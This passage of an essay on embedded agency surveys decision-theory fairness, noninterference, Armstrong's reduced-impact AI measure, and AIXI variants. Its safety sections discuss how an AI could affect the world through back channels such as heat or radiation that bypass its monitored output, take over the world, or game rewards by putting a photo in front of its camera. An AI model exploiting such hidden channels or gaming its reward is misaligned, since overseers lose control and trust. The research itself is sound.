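| Translucent players | The actions and who notices a change of plan | Only if all players are equally easy to read |
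| Heating Up game | The action and the heat from computing | No |

The toxin puzzle would be fair if the scanner predicted whether the person would actually drink, but the billionaire explicitly pays people who intend to drink and later change their minds. Translucent players can also get different payoffs for the same action. A player with a poker face may defect and get 5, while one who blushes defects and gets 1.

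Yudkowsky and Soares say that the payoff in Newcomb's problem doesn't depend on how or why an agent takes one box, as long as it does so "predictably". But the two programs with a week to answer show that an agent's predictability can depend on how it computes its choice, even when the choice is the same.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out a difficulty with their definition of a fair problem. Suppose someone has a copy of an agent that follows functional decision theory, whom they call Fiona, and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. Fiona always loses, while other agents may win. The game meets the definition as worded because the payoff depends only on the action, yet Yudkowsky and Soares consider it unfair to Fiona. Someone with a copy of any other deterministic agent could set up a game which that agent always loses. Their claim that functional decision theory matches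 or beats its rivals in every fair problem therefore needs a definition that excludes such games, which they don't have.

### No agent is best in every environment

An environment that can read an agent's code can base rewards on the code itself, whatever the agent does. Orseau and Ring use this in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* to prove that for every agent, some other agent does better in the long run in some environment. For any agent π, they construct an environment that always gives π a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. The environment just compares the agent's code with π's, so even a copy of π with one added instruction that does nothing would get the full reward.

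Hutter had already shown, using two worlds with opposite best first actions, that no agent can act optimally in every world. But an agent that knew which of the two it was in could choose the right first action. In Orseau and Ring's environment, knowing the environment doesn't help π, because π gets 0 whatever it does.

The result still allows some agent to have the highest average over all environments, and Orseau and Ring define their optimal agent by such an average. An environment that singles out π can't be much simpler than π, because its program has to identify π. If the shortest description of π takes 1,000 bits, that environment's weight under Legg and Hutter's scheme would be roughly 2<sup>−1,000</sup>, which is too small to matter. An environment that penalizes every program above a certain length is much simpler, so it gets much more weight.

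### Whether to set unfair problems aside

Yudkowsky and Soares want to exclude unfair problems because anyone can invent one in which a bad decision rule wins, so winning it is not evidence that a rule is good. Their example is a rule that always picks the alphabetically first action, which does very well if a predictor rewards exactly the agents that follow it.

Causal decision theorists have made the same complaint about Newcomb's problem, that it rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that anyone who predictably takes one box can get the million, and that agents have a say in their actions but not in the procedure that produces them. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects their standard of success. He holds that when both boxes are transparent, it is rational to take both, even though people who take one usually end up richer. If he is right, comparing what agents earn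 doesn't settle which of them is rational, even in a fair problem. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that the theory fails to take one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, though doing so was supposed to be one of its main attractions.

The argument against excluding unfair problems is that real environments contain them. Tennenholtz had in mind programs that act for different users on one computer. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict.

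A problem can still be fair when someone reads the agent's code. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read its source code. If the interviewer only wants to know whether the applicant would steal, the problem is fair, because she uses the code only as evidence of what the applicant would do. The problem becomes unfair if she rejects an honest applicant because its code resembles a thief's.

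The Heating Up game is a stronger reason to keep unfair problems. Its thermometer responds to temperature, not to the agent's decision theory, but the game still fails the fairness condition. Excluding every unfair problem would also exclude most of the physical effects of computing.

Fairness is a reasonable condition for comparing theories about which action to choose, since it prevents a theory from winning only because someone rewards its followers. It is much less useful for choosing a program. A programmer in Tennenholtz's game can submit the text that the other program checks for, and a programmer in the Heating Up game can store the answer to the hash in advance. The claim that agents can't choose their decision procedure doesn't apply to these programmers, or to an agent that can rewrite its own code before anyone reads it.

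## When an output channel captures all of an agent's influence

A model that separates the agent from its environment is accurate if nothing about the agent affects the environment except the actions it sends. This condition fails in the Heating Up game because a thermometer responds to heat, and in Tennenholtz's game because programs respond to each other's text. To check the condition for other systems, a modeller has to know what counts as an effect and who must be able to notice it. The oldest formal answer comes from computer security, where people who share a machine want to know what others can learn about their activity.

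### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, describe a shared computer by its possible states, the commands that change them, and a function that gives what each user sees in each state. A group of users *G* does not interfere with another group if deleting *G*'s commands never changes what anyone in the other group sees:

$$\text{view}_u(w) = \text{view}_u(w_{-G})$$

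Here view<sub>*u*</sub>(*w*) is what user *u* sees after the command sequence *w*, and *w*<sub>−*G*</sub> is *w* without *G*'s commands. The equation must hold for every *w* and every user *u* in the other group.

Suppose Ann and Bob share a computer, which receives three commands:

1. Ann starts a long calculation.
2. Bob writes 7 to his file.
3. Bob reads his file.

Bob sees a 7, and would see a 7 without Ann's command. If this holds for every other sequence, Ann does not interfere with Bob. But Ann's calculation also slows the computer and keeps its processor busy, so whether she interferes depends on what the modeller includes in Bob's view.

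| What Bob can see | With Ann's command | Without it | Does Ann interfere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file | 7 | 7 | No |
| The file and the delay | 7 after 3 seconds | 7 after 1 second | Yes |
| The file and the processor load | 7, load 90% | 7, load 10% | Yes |

The computer does the same thing in all three rows. Goguen and Meseguer assume the view contains everything the system outputs to a user. They expect users can also learn things in other ways, but do not try to describe those. A proof of noninterference therefore covers only what the modeller has listed as visible. Cryptographers face the same problem. In response, *Physically Observable Cryptography* (Micali and Reyzin, 2004) presents a model in which computation itself leaks information, for instance through power consumption or electromagnetic fields.

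Goguen and Meseguer also define when two groups communicate only through a channel, which is a set of commands. Deleting all of one group's other commands must leave the other group's view unchanged. If the agent's actions are the channel and its computing steps are the other commands, the definition is an exact version of the claim that the output channel captures all of the agent's influence on its environment.

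In Hutter's model, the output channel captures all of the agent's influence by construction, because the environment can't read the agent's work tape. This isn't true of the Heating Up game, where a program that reverses the hash and then sends P gets a reward of 0, but would get 1 if it sent P without doing the hashing.

A modeller can delete computing steps only if the model includes them. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean similarly concludes that noninterference and several of its extensions have to take programs as explicit inputs to the system to treat causes properly. The Heating Up game led to the same remedy.

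### When the message depends on the reasoning

Deleting an agent's computing steps is a good test of whether an output channel captures all the agent's influence, provided each action command states what it sends, as "send P" does. If the command is "send whatever is in the register", deleting those steps changes the message, so the channel fails the test even if the agent has no influence outside it.

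Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, illustrates this difficulty with the example of a device that encrypts network traffic. Messages arrive at its Red side. Their contents pass through an encryption unit, while their headers, which the network has to read, go through a bypass. The Black side recombines the two and sends them out. The designer wants Red to affect Black only through the encryption unit and the bypass, but can't express this by requiring that Red not interfere with Black, because Red supplies everything Black sends.

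Rushby says that Goguen and Meseguer's original formulation of such policies was incorrect, and that Haigh and Young gave the first satisfactory correction. Haigh and Young's version deletes only those Red commands whose effects could not have reached Black through a later command of the encryption unit or the bypass.

For an agent, the reasoning part corresponds to Red, the output wire to the intermediary, and the environment to Black. Suppose the agent reasons, sends a message, and reasons again. The modeller keeps the first piece of reasoning, because the message may depend on it, and deletes the second. If the deletion changes the environment's view, the second piece of reasoning affected the environment by some route other than the wire.

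She also has to check the shorter sequence that stops before the message. If the first piece of reasoning has already warmed a thermometer by then, deleting that reasoning changes the environment's view, so the test still detects the heat.

No one can check infinitely many sequences one by one, but Rushby gives conditions on single commands that guarantee ordinary noninterference. The modeller decides which states look the same to the observer. States that look the same must give the observer the same outputs, and they must still look the same as each other after the same command is applied to each. A command from someone who is not supposed to interfere must also leave the state looking the same to the observer as before. If the observer's view includes temperature, a single computing step that changes the reading violates this last condition.

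### Comparing the future with and without the agent

Stuart Armstrong approached the problem from the perspective of AI safety in 2013. In *Reduced impact AI*, he imagines a comet heading for Earth and a giant laser on the moon that could vaporise it. He wants a very capable AI to work out where to aim, supply the coordinates, turn itself off and affect the world in no other way.

His starting point is that someone whose existence is undetectable fifty years later probably had very little impact. He turns this into a ratio of two probabilities:

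$$\frac{P(S \mid X, O, B)}{P(S \mid \neg X, \tilde{O}, B)}$$

The terms are as follows:

- *X* is the event that turns the AI on, such as an electron travelling down a wire. It has a tiny chance of failing, and ¬*X* means that it failed.
- *B* is background knowledge about the world before the AI started.
- *O* is the AI's output message.
- *Õ* is the same message when random noise produced it.
- *S* is a slightly blurred record of every particle in a slice of the future, for example fifty years from now. Nothing can influence the world sixty years from now without passing through this slice.
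- *P* is the probability that an idealised reasoner with almost unlimited time and memory would assign. The AI can't calculate *P* exactly, so it estimates it.

If the ratio is close to 1, someone who already knows the background and the message learns almost nothing more about whether the AI ran by observing the future. Any traces the AI left must then have come through the message.

The ratio's denominator requires a message even though the AI is off. To supply one, Armstrong connects the output wire to a container of noisy gas, whose random pressure changes produce the message. A useful message is extremely unlikely to appear this way, but that doesn't affect the ratio, which takes the message as given and compares only what happens afterwards.

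*Õ* is specified separately because a reasoner who saw perfect laser coordinates would not believe that gas had typed them. It would conclude that something else, perhaps a cosmic ray, had turned the AI on after all. Specifying *Õ* rules this out, because under *Õ* the message came from the gas.

### How waste heat changes the ratio

Suppose the only trace of the AI's heat in the future slice is an old log that records whether its room was warm that day. If the gas typed the coordinates, the room was warm with probability 0.1. If the AI found the same coordinates by a long calculation, the probability was 0.3. An entry of "warm" then gives a ratio of 0.3/0.1 = 3, and an entry of "cool" gives 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. The AI expects an average of

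$$0.3 \times 3 + 0.7 \times 0.78 \approx 1.44$$

The heat is a back channel, a route of influence other than the message. A shorter calculation that raises the probability of a warm room to only 0.12 gives an average of 1.004. If the AI's estimates match *P*, this average is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if running the AI doesn't affect the log.

The ratio also depends on how legible the log remains. If it has faded so much that a reader misreads the entry 40 percent of the time, the average for the long calculation falls from 1.44 to 1.007, even though the room was just as hot.

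In the Heating Up game, suppose the box of prizes destroys itself by accident 1 percent of the time when the computer stays cool and 99 percent when it gets hot. A program that sends P immediately has an average ratio of 1. A program that reverses the hash and then sends P has an average ratio of about 98, so the ratio distinguishes the two programs even though they send the same action.

Armstrong's AI chooses the action *a* that maximizes

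$$E'(U \mid a) - \lambda\, E'\!\left(\frac{P(S \mid X, O, B)}{P(S \mid \neg X, \tilde{O}, B)} \;\middle|\; a\right)$$

*U* measures success at the task on a scale from 0 to 1, *E*′ is the AI's own expectation, and λ sets the importance of avoiding back channels. Both *S* and *O* depend on *a*. If the long calculation gives an expected *U* of 0.95 and the short one gives 0.90, the AI prefers the short one when λ is above about 0.11.

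This puts the effect of heat into the payoff, but the agent is no longer separate from its environment. To estimate the probability of a warm room, the AI has to model itself as a machine in that room. It also has to compute before it can compare its options, and the heat from that computing has escaped by the time it chooses. The same problem arose for time in the regress of metareasoning.

A designer can instead count the heat as part of the output channel, *O*. Armstrong suggests that *O* could include a camera feed of the AI. If it also includes the temperature log, both halves of the ratio are conditioned on the same reading, and the average returns to 1. The room is still warm, but the designer now permits the warmth as an output. Armstrong describes the result as an AI that has no back channels but may still have a large impact, and he warns that the output channel itself remains dangerous.

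### Objections to the message and the baseline

A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that specifying which messages to allow might be as hard as building a human-level AI. If the range is too narrow, the answer is useless, and if it is too wide, the AI can do almost anything through it. Armstrong replied that in the laser example it seems enough to define *O* as the output of a particular wire, provided people get no useful information about the AI in any other way. This makes the message easy to identify, but it assumes that people will learn about the AI only through the wire. If someone looks into the room, the future will contain evidence of the AI that did not come through the message, and the ratio will rise.

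Another objection was that random noise is very unlikely to produce a particular long message. For a 100-byte message, the probability is about 1 in 10<sup>241</sup>, so almost any other explanation is more likely, including aliens manipulating the gas. *Õ* rules out a source other than the gas, but not something that controls the gas. An AI that took such explanations seriously might misjudge its effect on the real world. The commenter suggested asking for one bit at a time, since the gas would produce the right bit half the time.

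The amount of blurring in *S* also matters, because too much might make the idealised reasoner miss an AI that had taken over the world, while too little could let it detect even an AI that had only sent its message. Armstrong answered that the amount doesn't need to be very precise, because fifty years later the AI's activity in its room would be very hard to detect even with little blurring, while an AI that had spread across the universe would be obvious even with a lot.

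An earlier version of the proposal compared the AI's answer with a null output, in which the AI says nothing. Critics pointed out that silence also has consequences, since the people who built the AI would react to it. An AI that always gave the null output could also vary the timing of its display and the radiation from its circuits, and a definition that treats all these variations as the same null output does not limit them. Armstrong replied to the general worry about side effects that an AI able to predict a large one would do nothing, which he accepted would make it safe but not useful.

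The 2013 formula compares the AI with one that never started, so radiation and timing count as differences unless noise hides them. But this baseline isn't neutral either. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, note that if the AI failed to start, its designers would probably try again, so the comparison world might soon contain the AI too. They suggest that other methods could make the AI ignore these attempts, but don't work out the details.

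### Why the ratio can't be exactly 1

Armstrong and Levinstein accept that everything an AI does, or doesn't do, has some physical effect. Even turning on rather than staying off moves particles, and the disturbance spreads. An idealised reasoner who knew everything about a future time slice might always be able to tell that the AI had run.

Armstrong and Levinstein therefore consider giving the reasoner a random sample of the slice and enlarging it until the average ratio, or its inverse, exceeds 10. The larger the sample needed, the better hidden the AI is. Suppose the slice contains 1,000 independent records like the temperature log. The averages for separate records multiply, so the reasoner needs 7 records to detect the long calculation and 520 to detect the short one. Armstrong and Levinstein subtract this sample size as a penalty, which seems to be a slip, because it would penalise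 the better-hidden AI more.

Another of their measures compares the probable values of millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, with the AI on and off. The AI's own electricity consumption can't be one of these variables because it depends too directly on whether the AI is on, but a whole county's consumption can be if the AI's share disappears among everyone else's. The modeller's choice of variables therefore determines how visible internal resource use is under this measure.

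Armstrong and Levinstein also distinguish effects the AI could predict from those it could not. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins by one vote. The breakfast changed the result, but in an election that close, many other small things could have too. They don't count this as a high impact, because the AI could not have predicted it.

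### The boundary as an abstraction

The researcher John Wentworth divides the world into a system, things far away from it, and noisy variables in between, such as air molecules. The noise wipes out most of the detail about the system before it can reach anything far away. Wentworth defines an agent's output as the summary of the system that still makes a difference far away, so he doesn't have to start from a wire or a list of commands.

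Two distant stars are an example. Each contains plasma that moves in complicated ways, but to work out one star's effect on the other, it is enough to know its total mass, its momentum and the position of its centre of mass.

Wentworth applies this to a laptop running a short program that sets *x* to 12 and prints 5*x* + 3. The user sees 63 on the screen but can't see the millions of changing voltages inside the laptop, so for her the output is 63. Someone who opens the case and measures the voltages learns more than the program's source code specifies, and Wentworth says that the abstraction is then leaking. "Far away" in his account does not always refer to distance, because a sensitive enough instrument can detect details that would otherwise be lost in noise.

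Suppose a second program also prints 63, but first does a long calculation and discards the result, so the laptop draws 20 watts instead of 5. Someone who looks only at the screen sees the same output from both programs. A neighbour who can read the building's electricity meter sees a total that includes the laptop's extra 15 watts and the power used by everyone's kettles and heaters. If the kettles and heaters make each reading vary by about 100 watts, she can learn almost nothing from one reading. But if she knows the building's usual consumption and the variations are independent, the average of 180 readings has a typical error of about 7.5 watts, and she will usually detect the extra 15.

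The boundary therefore depends on the observer's instruments, how long she watches, and the kind of information involved. The voltage of a single transistor is hard to detect from outside the computer. Totals, such as the energy a computer gives off or the mass of a star, are much more likely to be detectable despite the noise.

Wentworth also describes an agent's outputs as whatever it chooses when it optimizes. For example, a driver can count her car as part of herself because she plans as if she controls it. This description usually agrees with the earlier one, but they can disagree about heat. In the Heating Up game, the temperature affects the box, so it belongs in the output by the earlier description, but the agent can't choose it freely, as the pair (X, cool) showed.

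### Detecting an effect and caring about it

| Account | What counts as an effect | Who detects it | Is exact separation possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Any change in an observer's view | Users, through the view the modeller gives them | Yes, within the model |
| Armstrong's ratio | Evidence in the future that the AI ran, apart from its message | An idealised reasoner, as the AI imagines it | Probably not in a physical world |
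| Abstraction | Information about the system that survives the noise | Anything far away, with the instruments it has | Usually only approximately |

A computer can satisfy noninterference exactly if the modeller describes it only by the contents of its files, but it will probably fail if she also includes its temperature. The easiest way to get exact separation is therefore to leave things out of the model. Whether this is safe depends on what else in the environment responds to the computer. For example, the search that evolved Thompson's circuits kept connections that the chip's logic diagram did not show.

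The accounts can give different results for the same effect. Armstrong imagines an AI that adds a few paperclips to a huge, poorly recorded stream passing through its room. The ratio stays close to 1 because nobody could detect the extra paperclips fifty years later. Under noninterference, however, the AI has had an effect if any observer's view includes an exact count. The ratio also doesn't capture harm that leaves no trace, such as a hot room that makes someone feel ill for an afternoon.

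These accounts all measure whether something can detect an effect, not how much the effect matters. A temperature log in a forgotten archive can raise Armstrong's ratio without changing anything anyone cares about. If the computer in the Heating Up game is already at the limit, an extra tenth of a degree destroys all the prizes, even though most thermometers in the building would not register it.

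If the modeller knows in advance what in the environment responds to the computer's heat, and with what result, she can add the temperature to the output and still model the agent as outside the environment, as long as the environment doesn't change. If better instruments can appear in the environment, or the agent can alter its own hardware, her list of outputs may become incomplete.

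## Models in which the environment computes the agent

A modeller doesn't need a complete list of outputs if the agent is part of the environment. Orseau and Ring built such a model in 2012. They started with an agent that exchanges actions and observations with a separate environment, then moved the agent's code and memory into the environment, and finally made the environment run the code.

### An agent that rewrites itself

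The starting point combines Legg and Hutter's weighted average over environments with the limits on time and memory from bounded optimality. At each step, the agent's current program π<sub>*t*</sub> reads the last observation and outputs an action and the program that will run at the next step. It has a fixed number of computing steps and *l* bits of memory for this. If it runs out of either, the model uses default outputs. The value of a program is

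$$V(\pi_t, h_{<t}) = \sum_{a_t,\,\pi_{t+1}} \pi_t(a_t, \pi_{t+1} \mid o_{t-1}) \sum_{o_t} \rho(o_t \mid h_{<t}\, a_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(h_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, h_{1:t})\big]$$

Here *h*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> lists the actions *a* and observations *o* before step *t*, and *h*<sub>1:*t*</sub> also includes step *t*. The distribution ρ (rho) gives the probability of each observation. The function *u* gives a history a score between 0 and 1. The weight of step *t* is γ<sub>*t*</sub>, and the weights sum to 1. The expression in square brackets adds the score for this step to the value of the next program.

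In the heater example, a program could simulate the room in its first step and then replace itself with the single comparison, which needs much less memory. The replacement can raise the agent's score only through the actions it leads to, because ρ depends on past actions and observations but not on the programs. This agent can change its own code, but it still affects the environment only through its output channel.

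### Code that the environment can rewrite

In the second model, the agent only proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it gets. For example, a heater's owner might install an update overnight, or a power surge might change the heater's program from "heat if below 20" to "heat if above 20".

At first the agent still sends an action alongside its proposal, and the environment returns an observation alongside the new program. But the environment can read the action from the proposed program's memory and write the observation into the new program's memory. The proposal might have "heat" stored where the heater's switch can read it, and the next program might start with "20 degrees" in memory. Orseau and Ring therefore drop the separate actions and observations:

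$$V(\pi_t, h_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi'_t} \pi_t(\pi'_t) \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid h_{1:t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(h_{1:t}\,\pi_{t+1}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, h_{1:t})\big]$$

The agent's proposal is π′<sub>*t*</sub>, and the history now lists the actual programs and the proposals.

This agent can in principle predict that people will upgrade its code or give it new sensors. AIXI and AIXI-*tl* can't, because their models of the environment don't include their own code.

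The part of the agent that runs its program is still outside the environment. It is an idealised computer that returns the full result immediately, however long the calculation is. In the Heating Up game, this computer would reverse the hash without giving off any heat, so the modeller would have to add the heat herself.

### Letting the environment run the code

The third model removes the outside computer. The environment now produces both the proposal and the program that replaces it, so Orseau and Ring merge the two into a single step:

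$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

After the start, π<sub>*t*</sub> is just the contents of some part of the environment at time *t*. The equation no longer has a sum over the agent's outputs, because ρ covers everything that happens. The only thing left to choose is the initial program:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1)$$

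Π<sup>*l*</sup> is the set of programs of at most *l* bits. Without this limit, the best initial program might be infinitely long. The limit applies only at the start, and the agent can grow afterwards if the environment allows it.

This model doesn't need the first model's time limit, which specified how many computing steps the agent gets between actions. Here the agent's program runs as fast as the environment's physics allows, and the rest of the environment keeps changing while it runs.

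This model gives every program in the Heating Up game a definite value. The computer, the thermometer and the box are all part of the environment that ρ describes, and *u* can count the prizes, since Orseau and Ring allow π<sub>*t*</sub> to cover the whole environment after the start. The modeller needs a ρ that describes heat correctly, but she doesn't have to list temperature as an output.

### A pattern with a heart

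Orseau and Ring illustrate the third model with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change according to the same rule. In Conway's Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton, every cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are.

The agent starts as a square of *l* cells, and the cells around it can be in any state. Part of the square is a pattern called the heart. The agent scores 1 for every step in which its heart is intact and 0 otherwise, so the best initial pattern is the one whose heart survives longest on average. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart.

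Suppose the square is 10 by 10 cells and the game lasts 100 steps, each weighted equally. The heart is a two-by-two block of live cells, which never changes if nothing touches it. In half of the games, a glider approaches from the upper left and destroys the heart at step 40 if it is unprotected.

| Initial pattern | What happens if the glider comes | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| The heart alone | The heart survives 40 steps | 0.70 |
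| The heart and an eater in the glider's path | The eater absorbs the glider | 1.00 |
| The heart and a circuit that takes 60 steps to plan a defence | The glider arrives first | 0.70 |

An eater is a pattern of seven live cells that can absorb a glider and return to its original shape. It works here because the glider always comes from the same direction. If gliders could come from anywhere, the agent might have to detect and respond to them, which Orseau and Ring expect could require quite sophisticated learning.

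The circuit fails because it is too slow, although nobody set a time limit. It could also do harm while it runs, because existing Game of Life computers generally use gliders as signals, and a stray glider could hit the heart.

Orseau and Ring point out that an embedded agent can't compute anything without affecting its environment. If it calculates the consequences of its actions, the calculation has consequences too, so a complete calculation would have to include itself. Their definition avoids this problem by comparing the values of whole initial programs and choosing the best one, which may or may not reason about itself. Russell and Subramanian avoided the regress of metareasoning in much the same way.

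After the first step, the model has no fixed boundary around the agent. The heart could drift out of the original square, or *u* could count the live cells in the whole grid. Orseau and Ring therefore describe π<sub>*t*</sub> as a window onto whatever part of the environment the score depends on. They think their model makes it possible to discuss formally where an agent ends and what it means for one to die, but they don't answer either question.

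### What the modeller still has to supply

In the Game of Life example, the modeller knew the rule and the chance of a glider. For a real agent, she would need a distribution ρ over what happens in our universe. Soares objects that Orseau and Ring require a distribution that already describes our beliefs about the environment, so their model does little to explain how an agent inside the environment should arrive at such beliefs. Orseau and Ring accept part of this objection, writing that "we greatly lack insight into" ρ.

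The third model seems to Wyeth and Hutter to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. In the example, the highest score goes to a block and an eater that learn nothing, which supports their doubt. The model also doesn't specify what an agent should do next, because Orseau and Ring's equation returns only the initial contents of the agent's memory, whereas AIXI's returns an action for every history. Orseau and Ring concede that for narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, their model might be a step backward from bounded optimality because it hides the loop of actions and observations.

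These objections don't affect the account of computing. Given a correct ρ, the model includes the delay, heat and memory use of every program without further adjustment. Supplying ρ is the hard part, and for a real computer it would mean describing the physics of the machine and everything near it.

### Scoring an agent inside its universe

Soares wants a measure like Legg and Hutter's for agents that are part of their universe. He calls the task of defining one the naturalized interaction problem. Legg and Hutter had to specify which environments count, how to score an agent in each, and how much weight each environment gets. Soares argues that all three are difficult to specify when the agent is part of the universe.

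Legg and Hutter could use every computable environment with bounded rewards, because any agent can exchange signals with any of them. But most Turing machines don't contain a given agent, so it would be odd to score the agent on those. The measure should presumably cover only universes that "embed" the agent's program, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of "embed". Someone could claim that a heater's chip runs almost any program by choosing a contrived enough code for reading its changing voltages. The set of universes should also include the real one, which may not follow physics as we now understand it. Even with a suitable set, it isn't obvious how to give simpler universes more weight.

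Scoring the agent is hard because it requires comparing what the agent did with what it could have done. Suppose the heater's program sends "heat" at 18 degrees, and we want to know what would have happened if it had sent "off". In AIXI's model, we can rerun the environment program with "off" as its input. But if the universe is deterministic and computes the heater's program, that program never sends "off" at 18 degrees, so we have to imagine a change that would make it do so, such as different code or a damaged chip. The result depends on which change we imagine, because different code might also switch off the neighbour's identical heater, while a damaged chip might set the house on fire.

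Orseau and Ring's model partly answers the question of what the agent "could have done". The model defines this as what would have happened if the agent's memory had started with different bits. This makes sense for a programmer choosing those bits. But Orseau and Ring point out that programmers are also part of the environment, so what they type depends on earlier events, and asking what they could have typed raises the same difficulty.

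Soares also argues that the score should depend on what actually happens and not on the rewards the agent observes. An agent that gets rewards when its camera shows smiling faces might put a photograph in front of the lens. In Orseau and Ring's model, *u* can depend on the whole environment, so the score can be based on the people and not the photograph, although someone still has to define "people" in terms of the environment's states.

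Soares illustrates this with an agent whose goal is to make diamond, which he defines as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Scoring the agent requires finding those atoms in a Turing machine that simulates the universe, but the machine's tape contains only symbols. If the simulation uses quantum mechanics, there may be nothing in it that exactly matches the idea of an atom. Soares calls this problem ontology identification. It doesn't arise for an agent that scores points for live cells in the Game of Life, because the goal and the physics are both defined in terms of cells.

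### Joint AIXI

Another approach keeps AIXI's actions and percepts but changes what the agent believes about its own actions. AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI treats actions and percepts as a single sequence that one program could have produced. It chooses an action by considering what it would predict given each option.

The agent's own action therefore becomes evidence about the environment. In the heater example, AIXI gave the normal room a weight of 0.8 and the miswired room 0.2, so it sent "heat". For joint AIXI, each candidate program must also predict the first action. Suppose the program for the normal room predicts "heat" with probability 0.99, and the program for the miswired room gives "heat" and "off" equal probability.

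| First action the agent considers | Weight of the normal room | Weight of the miswired room | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heat" | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1.69 |
| "Off" | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1.73 |

The agent multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave to the action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The program for the normal room gave "off" a probability of only 0.01, so sending "off" would be strong evidence that the room is miswired. In the miswired room, "off" runs the heater and earns 1.8. Joint AIXI therefore sends "off", even though its weights favored the normal room before it considered its action. If the room is normal, "off" earns 0.8, whereas "heat" would have earned 1.8.

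Researchers had generally assumed that joint AIXI fails, but Wyeth and Hutter found little analysis of it. Their negative result uses a very simple environment, which gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent sends 1 and 0 whenever it sends 0. They show that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictions don't reliably converge on the right reward. The probability it gives to the whole series of correct rewards falls towards zero as the series gets longer. With AIXI's usual predictor, this probability never falls below some fixed positive number, whatever the actions.

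The positive result requires rescaling the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1. They can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing. If the predictor gives 0.6 to a 1 and 0.1 to a 0, the missing 0.3 is the chance that nothing follows. Dividing both numbers by their sum, 0.7, gives 0.86 and 0.14. With this change, joint AIXI learns to predict any computable environment that has no randomness and never stops, whatever actions it takes. Whether something similar holds for environments with randomness is an open problem.

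The negative result is limited because Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary picks the actions, and no computer program could generate the harmful sequence. A working joint AIXI would pick its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so its behaviour in ordinary environments remains unknown.

### Agents that can predict themselves

Joint AIXI is hard to analyse because it isn't one of the programs it considers. Its predictions cover computable processes and closely related ones, but its way of choosing actions is harder to compute than any of them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed Reflective AIXI, which removes this mismatch.

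One such model uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can also consult the oracle. A program can ask whether a given program, including itself, will output 1 with a probability greater than *q*. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering at random when the true probability is exactly *q*. Suppose a program asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle can answer at random.

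With a reflective oracle, the agent belongs to the same class of programs as the environments it considers, so it can consider an environment that contains another agent like itself, which ordinary AIXI can't do. Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent approach to embeddedness. A computer can approximate some reflective oracles more and more closely the longer it runs, which suggests a way to approximate the agent. In their view, the serious limitation of reflective AIXI is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it isn't clear how the agent would treat improvements to its own code.

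The Self-AIXI agent is uncertain about both its environment and its own policy. It keeps a separate set of beliefs about each, uses the beliefs about its policy to predict its future actions, and plans only one step ahead. Its inventors showed that it comes to behave like AIXI under certain assumptions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that planning only a fixed number of steps ahead can prevent the agent from coming to behave like AIXI, even if its beliefs allow for the truth.

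That work, from November 2025, combines joint prediction with agents that can consider themselves. Its agents have beliefs about "universes", each of which assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent's beliefs about its own actions make up its self-model. To choose a policy, the agent replaces the self-model with each candidate policy, keeps its predictions of the percepts that follow each action, and picks the candidate with the highest expected reward.

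Such an agent can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. With the payoffs from Tennenholtz's game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the agent is 60 percent sure that the other player is its copy, and otherwise expects an unrelated program that cooperates half the time. Suppose also that its own choice doesn't change this estimate. Cooperating then earns an average of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4, and defecting earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the chance of a copy is above about 43 percent.

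Because these agents give more weight to simpler universes, they expect other agents to resemble them. If a program takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of it takes little more than that, while a universe with two unrelated programs of the same length could take about 2,000.

The same reasoning can trap an agent. For any deterministic policy, some initial beliefs make the agent follow it forever, because the agent treats any departure from the policy as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. Since it never departs, it never finds out that it was wrong.

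### Whether these agents pay for computing

All these versions of AIXI change what the agent believes about its actions:

| Agent | How it models its own actions | Can its action be evidence about the environment? |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | As inputs from outside | No |
| Joint AIXI | As part of the same sequence as its percepts | Yes |
| Reflective AIXI | As outputs of a program that other agents can predict | No |
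| Self-AIXI | With separate beliefs about its policy | No |
| Embedded predictive agents | As part of a universe that contains the agent | Yes |

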